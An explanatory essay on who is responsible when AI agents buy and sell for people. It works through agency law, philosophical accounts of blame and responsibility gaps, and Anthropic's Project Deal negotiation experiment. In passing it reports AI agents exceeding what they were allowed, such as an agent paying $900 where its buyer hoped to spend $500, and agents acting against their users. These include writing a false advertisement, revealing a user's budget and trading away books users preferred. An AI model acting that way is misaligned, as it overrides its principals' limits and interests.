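# Responsibility gaps when AI agents represent people and firms in markets

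## Background: acting for someone else and being responsible

People and firms have long let others buy, sell and bargain for them. They now also use AI agents, software that pursues a goal over several steps without needing approval for each one. When an agent causes a loss, the person it acted for may not have known what it was doing, its developer may not have foreseen the loss, and blaming the software may make no sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. It seems that someone should be responsible for the harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. An ordinary sale illustrates these conditions, which are much older than computers.

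Suppose a woman asks a broker to sell her bicycle. She is the principal, the person or firm an agent acts for. She tells the broker that a mechanic once welded a crack in the frame, sets a minimum price and leaves the rest to him. The broker writes in the advertisement that the frame has never been damaged. The counterparty (the person or firm on the other side of a deal), here the buyer, pays $900 and a week later learns from a repair shop that the bicycle is worth $300.

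### Blame, explanation and payment

Asking who is responsible for the missing $600 can mean three things, and the answers differ.

To be blameworthy is to deserve blame for a wrong. The broker deserves blame because he knew about the weld, he chose the words, and nothing excuses him. The seller seems to deserve none, since she told him the truth and never saw the advertisement. That changes if she asked him to keep quiet about the weld or knew that he had lied for other clients. His firm may also deserve some blame, for example if it pays brokers only for sales and ignores complaints, though a decent firm can also employ a liar through bad luck.

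Answerability is owing others an explanation of what one did and why, whether or not one is to blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on criminal law, gives the example of a driver who hits a parked car. The owner should not blame the driver straight away, but can expect an account of what happened and can criticise a driver who shrugs and walks off. The account may be a justification (the driver swerved to miss a child) or an excuse (the steering failed in a well-maintained car). Either avoids blame while admitting that the driver did the damage. Saying that someone else was at the wheel is different, because it denies having done the damage at all.

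When a broker lies in an advertisement, the seller, as principal, will want to reply that the broker wrote it. That is true, but the buyer can still ask her why she chose this broker, what she told him and why she never read the advertisement. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012) argues that people are answerable for whatever reflects their own judgments about reasons, meaning that others can ask them to justify it. On that view, the seller answers for her choice of broker and her instructions, and the broker answers for the lie. Smith also argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, while David Shoemaker distinguishes three. Whichever of them is right, the seller owes the buyer an explanation even before anyone knows whether she deserves blame.

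Liability is a legal duty to bear or repair a loss, and it may exist without blame. (*Legal and Moral Responsibility* uses the word in a different sense, for openness to blame or conviction.) The seller is a party to the sale, so a court may well make her return money although she told no lie. The firm may have to pay under *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", a doctrine that makes an employer liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job. The reference entry *Respondeat Superior* dates the doctrine to seventeenth-century England and notes that it gives the injured party a better chance of recovering the money. Vicarious responsibility is responsibility for what another did because of one's relation to them. It can apply even to a seller who never appointed the broker. Under *Apparent Agency*, a jury instruction from the US Ninth Circuit, a seller whose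 words or conduct led the buyer to believe the broker was her agent is liable as if she had authorised him, provided that the buyer reasonably relied on that belief and suffered a loss as a result.

The kind of vicarious liability that employers bear still depends on someone's wrongdoing, here the broker's, while strict liability requires no proof that anyone was at fault. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* mentions an English offence of letting polluting matter into controlled water, which a person can commit with no way of knowing it was happening. The paper objects that a conviction condemns people who do not deserve it and burdens people who had no fair chance to avoid it. Only the objection about burdens applies to a duty to repay a buyer, since repayment need not condemn anybody.

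The UK's Food Safety Act 1990 provides a halfway arrangement. If the prosecution proves that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, she is convicted unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. Under a similar rule for brokers' firms, a firm would be liable once the buyer had shown the advertisement to be false, unless the firm proved that it had been careful.

### Control and knowledge

People may therefore have to pay even if they did nothing wrong. Blame is harder to assign because it has conditions. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle held that people deserve praise and blame for what they do voluntarily, and that compulsion and ignorance make an act involuntary. His example of compulsion is a man carried off by the wind. One of his examples of ignorance is a man who set off a catapult when he meant only to show how it worked. Some scholars, listed in the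 notes of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubt that he had the modern idea of moral responsibility in mind, but his distinction between voluntary and involuntary acts is still used.

In its modern form, the control condition requires that a responsible party could have acted otherwise and so affected the outcome. If an intruder breaks into the broker's account and rewrites an honest advertisement, the broker is excused for lack of control, like the man in the wind. The knowledge condition requires that a responsible party knew, or should have known, what the act would do. If a previous owner hid the weld under fresh paint, and neither the seller nor a careful inspection could have revealed it, the broker who writes "no damage" is excused by ignorance.

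Whether responsibility requires that a person could have acted otherwise is contested. *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a standard modern account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, treats this requirement as too demanding. It builds on a type of case due to Harry Frankfurt, which can be adapted to the bicycle sale. Suppose the broker lies by his own choice, while his manager, unknown to him, stands ready to manipulate his thinking and make him lie if he shows any sign of honesty. The manager never has to step in. The broker could not have ended up writing the truth, yet he seems fully to blame. *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer, 2006) distinguishes regulative control, which is real access to alternatives, from guidance control, which Fischer considers enough for responsibility. A person has guidance control when the act comes from his own decision mechanism and that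 mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. Roughly, the mechanism must register reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern and be able to act on them.

The choice between these accounts matters less for a principal than one might expect. On either account, the seller controls her own earlier conduct: whom she appoints, what she tells him, and whether she checks. She can be blamed for the false advertisement only through one of those acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* quotes a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio that describes how this works. If a person is responsible for one thing, that thing causes another, and the person meets the knowledge condition, then she is responsible for the other thing too.

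So responsibility depends heavily on knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, an employee at a fitness centre, who presses a wall button he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him unless it is his own fault, as it would be if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or overlooked a conspicuous warning above the button. Aristotle also held that ignorance is no excuse when it comes from carelessness, and noted that lawmakers doubled the penalties for drunken offenders, who could have avoided getting drunk.

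Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be responsible for an outcome. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that she must have believed that an event of just this kind could result. Others, including Fischer, think a more general belief is enough, such as the belief that someone might get hurt. A seller will rarely foresee that her broker will lie about a weld, but she may well know that brokers exaggerate. If the general belief is enough, many principals meet the knowledge condition, and many apparent responsibility gaps close.

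Zimmerman also has an argument that implies responsibility gaps even where no machine is involved. If ignorance excuses, and if a person is to blame for ignorance only because of some earlier act that she knew to be wrong, then blame for any unwitting harm must trace back to knowing wrongdoing. Often there was none, so the argument would excuse many ordinary careless people. Its critics reply that a person can be to blame for unwitting harm if she could and should have known, and anyone who wants to blame careless principals needs that reply to be right.

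### The same sale through an AI agent

A seller could also use an AI agent instead of a broker. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025) count something as an agent if it can perceive its surroundings and act on them by itself to pursue a goal. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to "get me a better mobile phone contract". The agent retrieves offers from a price-comparison website, selects one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges for the cancellation fee to be paid from the user's bank account.

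Most such agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to generate more text, one fragment at a time. The model can only generate text, so ordinary software around it turns some of that text into action. This software gives the model instructions from the firm that runs the service and from the user, along with a list of tools, such as a web search, an email account or a form for posting advertisements. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives for its next step. This repeats until the task is complete or some limit stops it. Spending works the same way, through software that has access to a card or an account, often with conditions such as a maximum amount or user confirmation before a large payment.

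In the bicycle sale, the seller types a few notes, including one about the weld, and asks for a good price. The model writes an advertisement containing a phrase common in such advertisements, "frame in perfect condition", and the software posts it. No human wrote that claim, and the buyer was the first to read it. Gabriel and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which a lawyer asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback and it sends the brief beyond the in-house team. They point out that an agent could ask more questions before acting, but people would then lose some of the convenience they wanted from it. A user's lack of control is therefore partly a choice that she and the designers made.

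The human sale involved a seller, a broker, his firm and a buyer. The new one has a different cast.

| Party | In the bicycle sale | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The seller | Her notes, the lowest price, whether to ask for a preview | The wording of the advertisement |
| Deploying firm | The company that offers the selling service | Standing instructions, tools, spending limits, checks before posting | The state of this bicycle |
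| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Training, testing, general safeguards | That anyone is selling a bicycle |
| Platform | The marketplace that carries the advertisement | Rules for listings, refunds and access by software | Whether the advertisement is true |
| Counterparty | The buyer | Whether to inspect the bicycle or ask questions | The weld, and perhaps that software wrote the text |

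One company may fill several of these roles, and the user is not always the principal. When a shop deploys an agent to deal with its customers, the shop is the principal and the customer using the agent is the counterparty. The developer is the main new party. Unlike a human broker's former teachers, it can have a stake in the agent's dealings. Gabriel and colleagues observe that the developer is a third party to every exchange between a person and an AI system, and that its goals may or may not match the user's.

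When many parties contribute to a harm, responsibility can be hard to trace even though it still exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) calls this the problem of many hands. Its classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and weak follow-up on accident reports all played a part. Analysts found it hard to blame any single person, but many of those involved could have acted differently. A responsibility gap would be worse, because even after a full inquiry, nobody would be found to have had enough control and knowledge to deserve the blame.

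### Doing wrong and suffering wrong

In the human sale, most of the blame fell on the broker. Whether any of it can fall on an AI agent depends on whether the agent has moral agency, the capacity to do wrong. The term "moral status" covers both this and moral patiency, the capacity to be wronged. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, because people can wrong it but it does no wrong when it pulls a vase off a table. Whether people can wrong an AI system is a serious question with its own literature, but it has no bearing on who answers for the buyer's $600.

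Like the baby, an AI agent might escape blame without having an excuse. Philosophers building on P. F. Strawson's work distinguish excuses from exemptions. An excuse clears someone who remains open to blame in general, such as the broker whose account the intruder hacked. An exemption applies to beings from whom one cannot reasonably demand better behaviour. Many philosophers draw the line at moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations. A program whose output changes when someone adds a rule against false advertising passes a crude version of that test. On Fischer's account, a responsible agent must also have come to see itself as a fair target for other people's moral reactions, and it is much less clear what would count as that in software.

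An AI agent could be a moral agent, an instrument, or something in between. A moral agent's acts can be right or wrong, and others can hold it responsible for them. An instrument is something others act through, and it bears no responsibility. If the AI agent is an instrument, any blame must fall on the people and firms around it, but in 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes none of them can fairly be blamed.

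## Matthias's learning elevator: the argument that no one is responsible

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias imagines an office tower with elevators that learn from the building's traffic to shorten waiting times. Such elevators already existed in 2004. One day the system leaves an important executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses a business meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer can deny responsibility because the elevators have changed their own settings since delivery, and the manufacturer could no longer predict or control what they would do in a given situation. Matthias accepts this defence. His example leaves out the building's owner, who operates the elevators, but his general argument covers operators too.

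### Why a learning elevator makes mistakes

The elevators use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a score for the result, and changes its settings so that actions with high scores become more likely. For an elevator, the score might drop with every second that somebody waits. Matthias describes a ninety-floor tower with sixteen elevators and a week-long conference on the 34th floor. Idle elevators should wait on that floor during the conference but not afterwards. Because traffic keeps changing, the program has to keep learning while people use the elevators, and it can test a new pattern only on them.

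Some of the elevator's trials go badly. Matthias therefore regards error as part of the method, not merely a product flaw, and holds that a designer must permit errors if the system is to improve. Even if there is a mathematical proof that the average wait will eventually reach its minimum, waits may still be terrible for half an hour on any given day.

An engineer also can't find a future mistake by reading the program. An older expert system stores its knowledge as written rules that someone can inspect and correct, but a neural network stores it in a large table of numbers, and people can find out what the network has learned only by running test cases. If the elevator never stops learning, those numbers keep changing after the tests.

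### The argument step by step

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes how the machine will behave in normal use, so an operator who follows it can predict and control the machine. She is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, since everybody knows how candles behave. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

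Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. This requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. An operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, by telling the operator what the machine will do.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows. No manual can specify what it will do in a given situation, and the manufacturer cannot predict it either.
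4. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control over what the machine does.
5. So neither is responsible for it.

The conclusion that no one is responsible also requires the assumption that the elevator is not responsible. Matthias attributes the mistake to the machine but looks for responsibility only among people. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

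### Testing the premises

It is plausible that blame requires control, but Matthias applies the requirement to liability too. He says in a footnote that he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility together, including liability, and he concludes that manufacturers and operators can be neither morally responsible nor liable. But strict liability does not require control. A legislature could make a building's owner pay for losses caused by long waits, or insure against them, without blaming her for them.

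One of Matthias's own examples supports this argument. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias holds that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, for instance through taxes and insurance, but he does not call this a responsibility gap. If people can share the cost of a lost Mars vehicle without finding someone to blame, they can do the same for a missed meeting.

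The claim about manuals is also too narrow, because a manual can give an operator control without predicting every movement of the machine. Suppose it warns that the elevators learn, that they will sometimes neglect a floor, and that a switch turns the learning off. The owner still cannot foresee the half-hour on the 34th floor, but she can decide whether to buy the system, whether to turn off the learning on important days, and whether to keep one ordinary elevator in service. Matthias comes close to granting this in another footnote, where he writes that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such elevators if the manual does not properly advertise their dangers, though he adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

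Matthias is right that the manufacturer cannot predict who will wait where, but he is much less convincing about kinds of events. The manufacturer knows that a system that learns by trial and error will make somebody wait too long. On the view that Fischer defends, a general belief like this can satisfy the knowledge condition. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people do not need a guarantee to take precautions. Even if the manufacturer cannot remove all the errors, it could limit how bad they get by adding a fixed rule, outside the part that learns, that sends the nearest elevator to any call older than five minutes.

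Many AI agents do not fit Matthias's description, because the language model inside them does not change with use. The model that wrote "frame in perfect condition" in the bicycle advertisement need not have learned anything from earlier sales. Its output was hard to predict because nobody can read a model's numbers and work out what it will write in response to every possible set of notes. Applied to AI agents, the argument therefore has to rest more on this opacity, and on the wide variety of situations the agents meet, than on learning in use.

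Finally, somebody chose to install the elevators, knowing that they would be unpredictable. Porter's thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems defends a general version of this reply, tracing responsibility back to the human principals who made the decision. Matthias answers that modern societies cannot do without learning machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. That may be true, but the elevator case still doesn't look like a new kind of moral problem. If installing the elevators was reasonable and everyone took proper care, nobody did anything wrong, and the case resembles the Mars vehicle. If it was not reasonable, someone took a needless risk and deserves blame for it.

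### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias noticed only one of at least four problems. They call his a culpability gap, in which something has gone wrong and everyone who might deserve blame has a legitimate excuse. Suppose a café's purchasing agent orders thirty crates of milk instead of thirty bottles because the wholesaler has redesigned its order page. The café owner, the firm that runs the agent, the model's developer and the wholesaler all took normal care, and none of them could reasonably have foreseen how their choices would combine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the problem of many hands produced such gaps in bureaucracies and companies long before machine learning. AI adds more contributors and makes it harder for each of them to foresee the result.

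A moral accountability gap, which is a gap in answerability, arises when the use of AI leaves people unable to explain their own decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis that she cannot explain. In a market, a carpenter's quoting agent might quote a neighbour a third more than it quoted a stranger for the same table. When the neighbour asks why, the carpenter does not know, and the firm that sold him the agent treats its workings as a trade secret.

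Public bodies have a stricter duty to explain themselves, and the public accountability gap consists of failures to meet it. For example, a city might use an agent to rank bids for school meals. A caterer who loses the contract asks for the reasons, but the officials refer her to the software supplier, which declines to discuss it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute such failures partly to a shift in discretion from officials who met citizens in person to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the welfare systems of some US states.

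The active responsibility gap can exist before anyone has lost anything. It arises when people who design or use AI are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A manager at a company that sells shopping agents might track how many purchases the agents complete but not how many the customers wanted. She may believe that unwanted purchases are the bank's problem.

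Only the culpability gap matches Matthias's conclusion. In the other three examples, somebody probably deserves blame. The carpenter could have chosen an agent that records its reasons, the city could have insisted on disclosure in its contract, and the manager should have asked about the customers. These failures are important, but the people behind them had enough control and knowledge to do better.

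Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to worry about the culpability gap. If people can legitimately escape blame for what their systems do, they have less incentive to make the systems safe. Victims are less likely to receive compensation. And people who have been wronged may have no one to direct their anger at, which could lead them to look for a scapegoat.

### Careful people and careless people

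Some philosophers deny that this gap exists. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) rejects the assumption, shared by pessimists and optimists about AI, that technology has opened one. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of humans and AI agents, describes his alternative as a corrective, forward-looking kind of responsibility. In the tower, this would presumably mean finding someone to repair the elevators and keep them from stranding anyone else. That would help future passengers, but it would not settle whether anyone deserves blame for the meeting the executive has already missed.

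Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, takes a more cautious line. He defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does, because the system is autonomous. He does not deny that this could happen, but he asks when it would. His test case is an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict once it has left. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not have predicted what the vehicle would do. The same holds, more strongly, for someone who knows that the risk is high and goes ahead anyway, or who wants the vehicle to hurt people.

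So a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs thinks believers in responsibility gaps have not described such cases clearly. He also thinks this restriction removes most of the worry about incentives, because a gap doesn't excuse carelessness if careless people still deserve blame. He treats compensation as a separate question from blame.

This works against Matthias's elevator. A manufacturer that ignored the obvious risk of very long waits was negligent, however much its product had learned since delivery. It is harder to say what counts as being careful, a problem Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise against Simpson and Müller, two philosophers who compared AI to bridges. A bridge may collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and people accept that nobody is to blame. But engineers have established standards for bridges, and whether anyone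 can set similar standards for AI is, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say, the point in dispute. If nobody knows how much testing a purchasing agent needs, it is hard to tell whether the firm that released it was careless.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, makes two objections to Königs, one of which is about the definition of a responsibility gap. Champagne argues that a responsibility gap that is not a problem is not a responsibility gap, just as a calamity that bothers nobody is not a calamity. Königs anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he says that if the definition of a gap includes the idea that someone *ought* to be responsible, he would claim that there are no gaps. The disagreement about whether anything bad has happened is the same under either definition.

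Champagne also objects that Königs underestimates autonomy. When a machine malfunctions, people normally infer that its manufacturer was negligent, but a learning machine can do harm while working as intended. Champagne cites Matthias's elevator and argues that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do. Yet he also says that only autonomy in a strict sense, similar to free will, creates responsibility gaps, and that no one has yet built robots that make their own decisions. By that standard, the elevator creates no gap. It follows a score that its designers chose, in a building that its owner chose, and both can limit what it does.

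### Too many responsible people

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harms caused by AI usually leave too many people responsible rather than too few. He uses "responsible" to mean answerable. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. Kiener illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can say only that he did his best and could not prevent it.

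Smith's view, that people answer for whatever reflects their judgment, would not give this result, because the accident reflects no judgment of the driver's. Kiener supports his own view with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today but could not has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, a driver who fulfilled the duty to guard against hitting people but still hit someone should face the family and answer their questions. Kiener regards this argument as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but not as conclusive.

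Kiener then applies it to a self-driving car. Carol designed software that speeds up when the sensors report clear conditions, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, not half of it, because a person is either answerable or not. The same goes for testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed to it. But nobody can realistically question all of these people, and it would be unfair to pick out a few at random. One of them can solve this by volunteering, which gives everyone else permission to hold that person answerable.

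In Matthias's tower, then, the manufacturer, the firm that installed the elevators and the owner would all owe the executive an explanation, and one of them could offer to give it. This result is attractive and would suit a company that runs shopping agents and promises in advance to answer for their mistakes. But Kiener's condition applies only where someone has a duty to guard against the loss, and in markets often no one does. An agent that sells one person's bicycle quickly may take a customer from a rival seller, and nobody had a duty to prevent that. An explanation also doesn't recover any money, and on Kiener's account someone who has shown that she took due care can still avoid paying.

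One objection is that people who ask about responsibility gaps want to know who is to blame, and abundant answerability does not settle that. Kiener replies that once a society has a fair and workable way of making people answer for harms, it is not clear why it would also *need* someone to blame. Blame is still appropriate if the answers reveal a fault. This reply is convincing when everyone was careful, but when someone was careless, the practice depends on people telling the truth about their mistakes, and the prospect of blame and payment gives them a reason not to.

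### Control in the wrong place

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) go further than Königs and argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent has done, but no human is open to blame for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do something impossible, so someone must be open to blame. If the machine is not a moral agent, that someone must be a human, which contradicts the definition.

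The argument succeeds only against gaps defined in this way. Königs's definition does not require blame to be fitting. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer for the executive's wait, and he does not think anyone else should be blamed, so his position is not self-contradictory, though it may be mistaken.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive about why people *think* they see gaps. Sometimes a harm is just an accident and no one is to blame. In other cases the people to blame acted much earlier and somewhere else. A self-driving car has no operator, but it has what they call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, and an engineer's negligence may have caused a crash. They also warn against asking how much blame a human would deserve for doing what the machine did. The false bicycle advertisement, for example, would be a lie if it came from a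 broker, so it is natural to look for a liar. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest comparing machines with young children instead, since nobody sees a responsibility gap when a small child says something false.

They propose to worry about control gaps. By moral control they mean roughly what Fischer calls guidance control, the ability to respond to moral reasons. An elevator has no such ability, but its designers can make it behave as if it did, for instance by ensuring it never neglects anyone for long. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, and the sign of this is that it exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even on nights when he gets home safely, but a sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes does not, since the gap doesn't depend on whether an accident happens.

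On this view, enablers have a duty to close control gaps, and they are normally to blame for the harm if they fail. They can let people intervene effectively, build in safety barriers, or restrict where the system operates. Turning the machine into a genuine moral agent would also work, if anyone could do it. One barrier Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention is software that limits the financial risks a company's employees can take. A spending limit on a purchasing agent is the same kind of barrier, and the five-minute rule in the elevators would be too.

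Critics have objected that this would make a machine acceptable as soon as it made fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that the standard for machines may be higher. They do not say how high, and this matters because on their view an elevator has a control gap only if its risks are unacceptable. They also leave open the case in which a machine poses an unacceptable risk that its enablers could not have discovered, even with great care. The enablers would then have an excuse, and no one would be to blame for the control gap.

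In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. A control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. The elevators could have both problems. The owner might be unable to tell whether the software's learning, the installer's settings or a broken sensor caused the long wait. The manufacturer might be the only party able to set a maximum wait, while only the owner hears from stranded passengers.

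### The gap that remains

Matthias's argument does not show that no one can be responsible for what a learning machine does. If the manufacturer could easily have limited the wait and did not, it is to blame, and so is an owner who ignored complaints. If both took every reasonable precaution and the executive was still stranded, nobody is to blame. That is a culpability gap of a sort, but ordinary elevators also sometimes strand people when nobody is to blame, and the law can decide who pays in either case.

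The epistemic gap is more troubling. In many cases nobody can tell whether the manufacturer was careful or careless, because the evidence is inside a learning system or a company's files, or because there is no agreed standard of care. AI agents in markets make this worse. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep operating after its owner has died, or that its owners may hide behind anonymous shell companies. In such cases there may be someone to blame, but the victim has no way to find her. Firms cannot close this gap by pointing out that the agent learned, but they can narrow it by keeping records of what their agents did and who set their limits.

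## Project Deal: AI agents that bargained for 69 people

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has records of this kind for one small market. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings for a week. Because Anthropic chose which model each agent ran on, it could later work out how much a weaker agent cost its user.

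### How the market worked

Sixty-nine employees in the San Francisco office volunteered. Each had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Their answers went into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work.

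The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging service. Software picked agents at random, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in once trading began, and the agents did not check with their users before agreeing to a price. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

Anthropic ran three other markets alongside this real one, with the same people and belongings. In two of the four, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Anthropic kept this comparison secret until the participants had answered a survey about the results of all four markets. The real market used only Opus, so the sales made by Haiku agents were simulated and cost nobody any money.

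### What a weaker agent cost

Because participants were assigned models at random, Anthropic could estimate the effect of the model itself. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p |
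|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price estimates compare sales of the same item in different markets. The median item sold for $12, so an advantage of around $2.50 is about a fifth of that. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus, but these averages cover different items, which may explain some of the gap. Anthropic concedes that even the item-by-item estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals. In its most striking example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for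 $38.

The participants do not seem to have noticed the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as even-handed. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the seller and the buyer, the ratings of a Haiku user who sold for too little and paid too much would cancel out. The participants' rankings are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. They could also compare their results side by side, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

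The experiment was a one-week pilot. The participants were employees of an AI company who had volunteered, and they traded with colleagues using the company's money. One participant asked his agent to be nice and not haggle.

### Whether the disadvantage recurs

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar disadvantage for agents with clearly weaker models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, they had agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and property, using real retail prices. Compared with negotiations between two agents running on DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, sellers with weaker models earned 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst case. Buyers with weaker models paid up to about 2% more.

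Some agents also ignored their budgets. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article about the same research, mentions an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500. A spending limit outside the model could have prevented that loss. The buyer will see it on her bank statement, but she would be unlikely to notice an overpayment of 2%.

The disadvantage is less predictable when the agents come from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When they replaced a buyer running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini and kept the same seller, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, the worst result of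 any seller in those pairings. Paying for a highly capable agent therefore does not guarantee a good price, though it does protect against the worst mistakes. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest never did.

The studies disagree about how much a principal's instructions matter. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. By contrast, in a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), people wrote instructions for agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on every main measure, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the figures agents were given for each side's cost of delay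 accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how they split the gains.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices traded books, again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Tough agents still had a slight advantage, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news story based on *Financial Times* reporting. Some cooperative agents accepted books their users liked less so that everyone would get one, which makes it unclear whose interests they were serving.

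These differences affect who has control. If a seller can raise the price by rewriting a sentence, she has some control over what she gets. If only a better model would help, she has that control only if she knows which model she has and can change it.

### The $27 lost on a bicycle

Suppose the $38 sale had been real. The owner controlled whether to sell the bicycle and the lowest price she would take. Setting a $60 minimum would have prevented the loss but might also have prevented the sale. She did not know that she had the weaker agent or that anyone would pay $65. The buyer did not know about the models either, and paying a low price does not wrong anyone. In one of the all-Opus markets, his own agent carelessly told everyone that he had up to $100 to spend.

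Anthropic was the developer, the deploying firm and the marketplace. It assigned the models at random and knew who had Haiku, so it had control and knew more than anyone else, although before the experiment it could only suspect that Haiku would do worse. If it had used a mixed market for the real trades, it would have owed the bicycle's owner an explanation.

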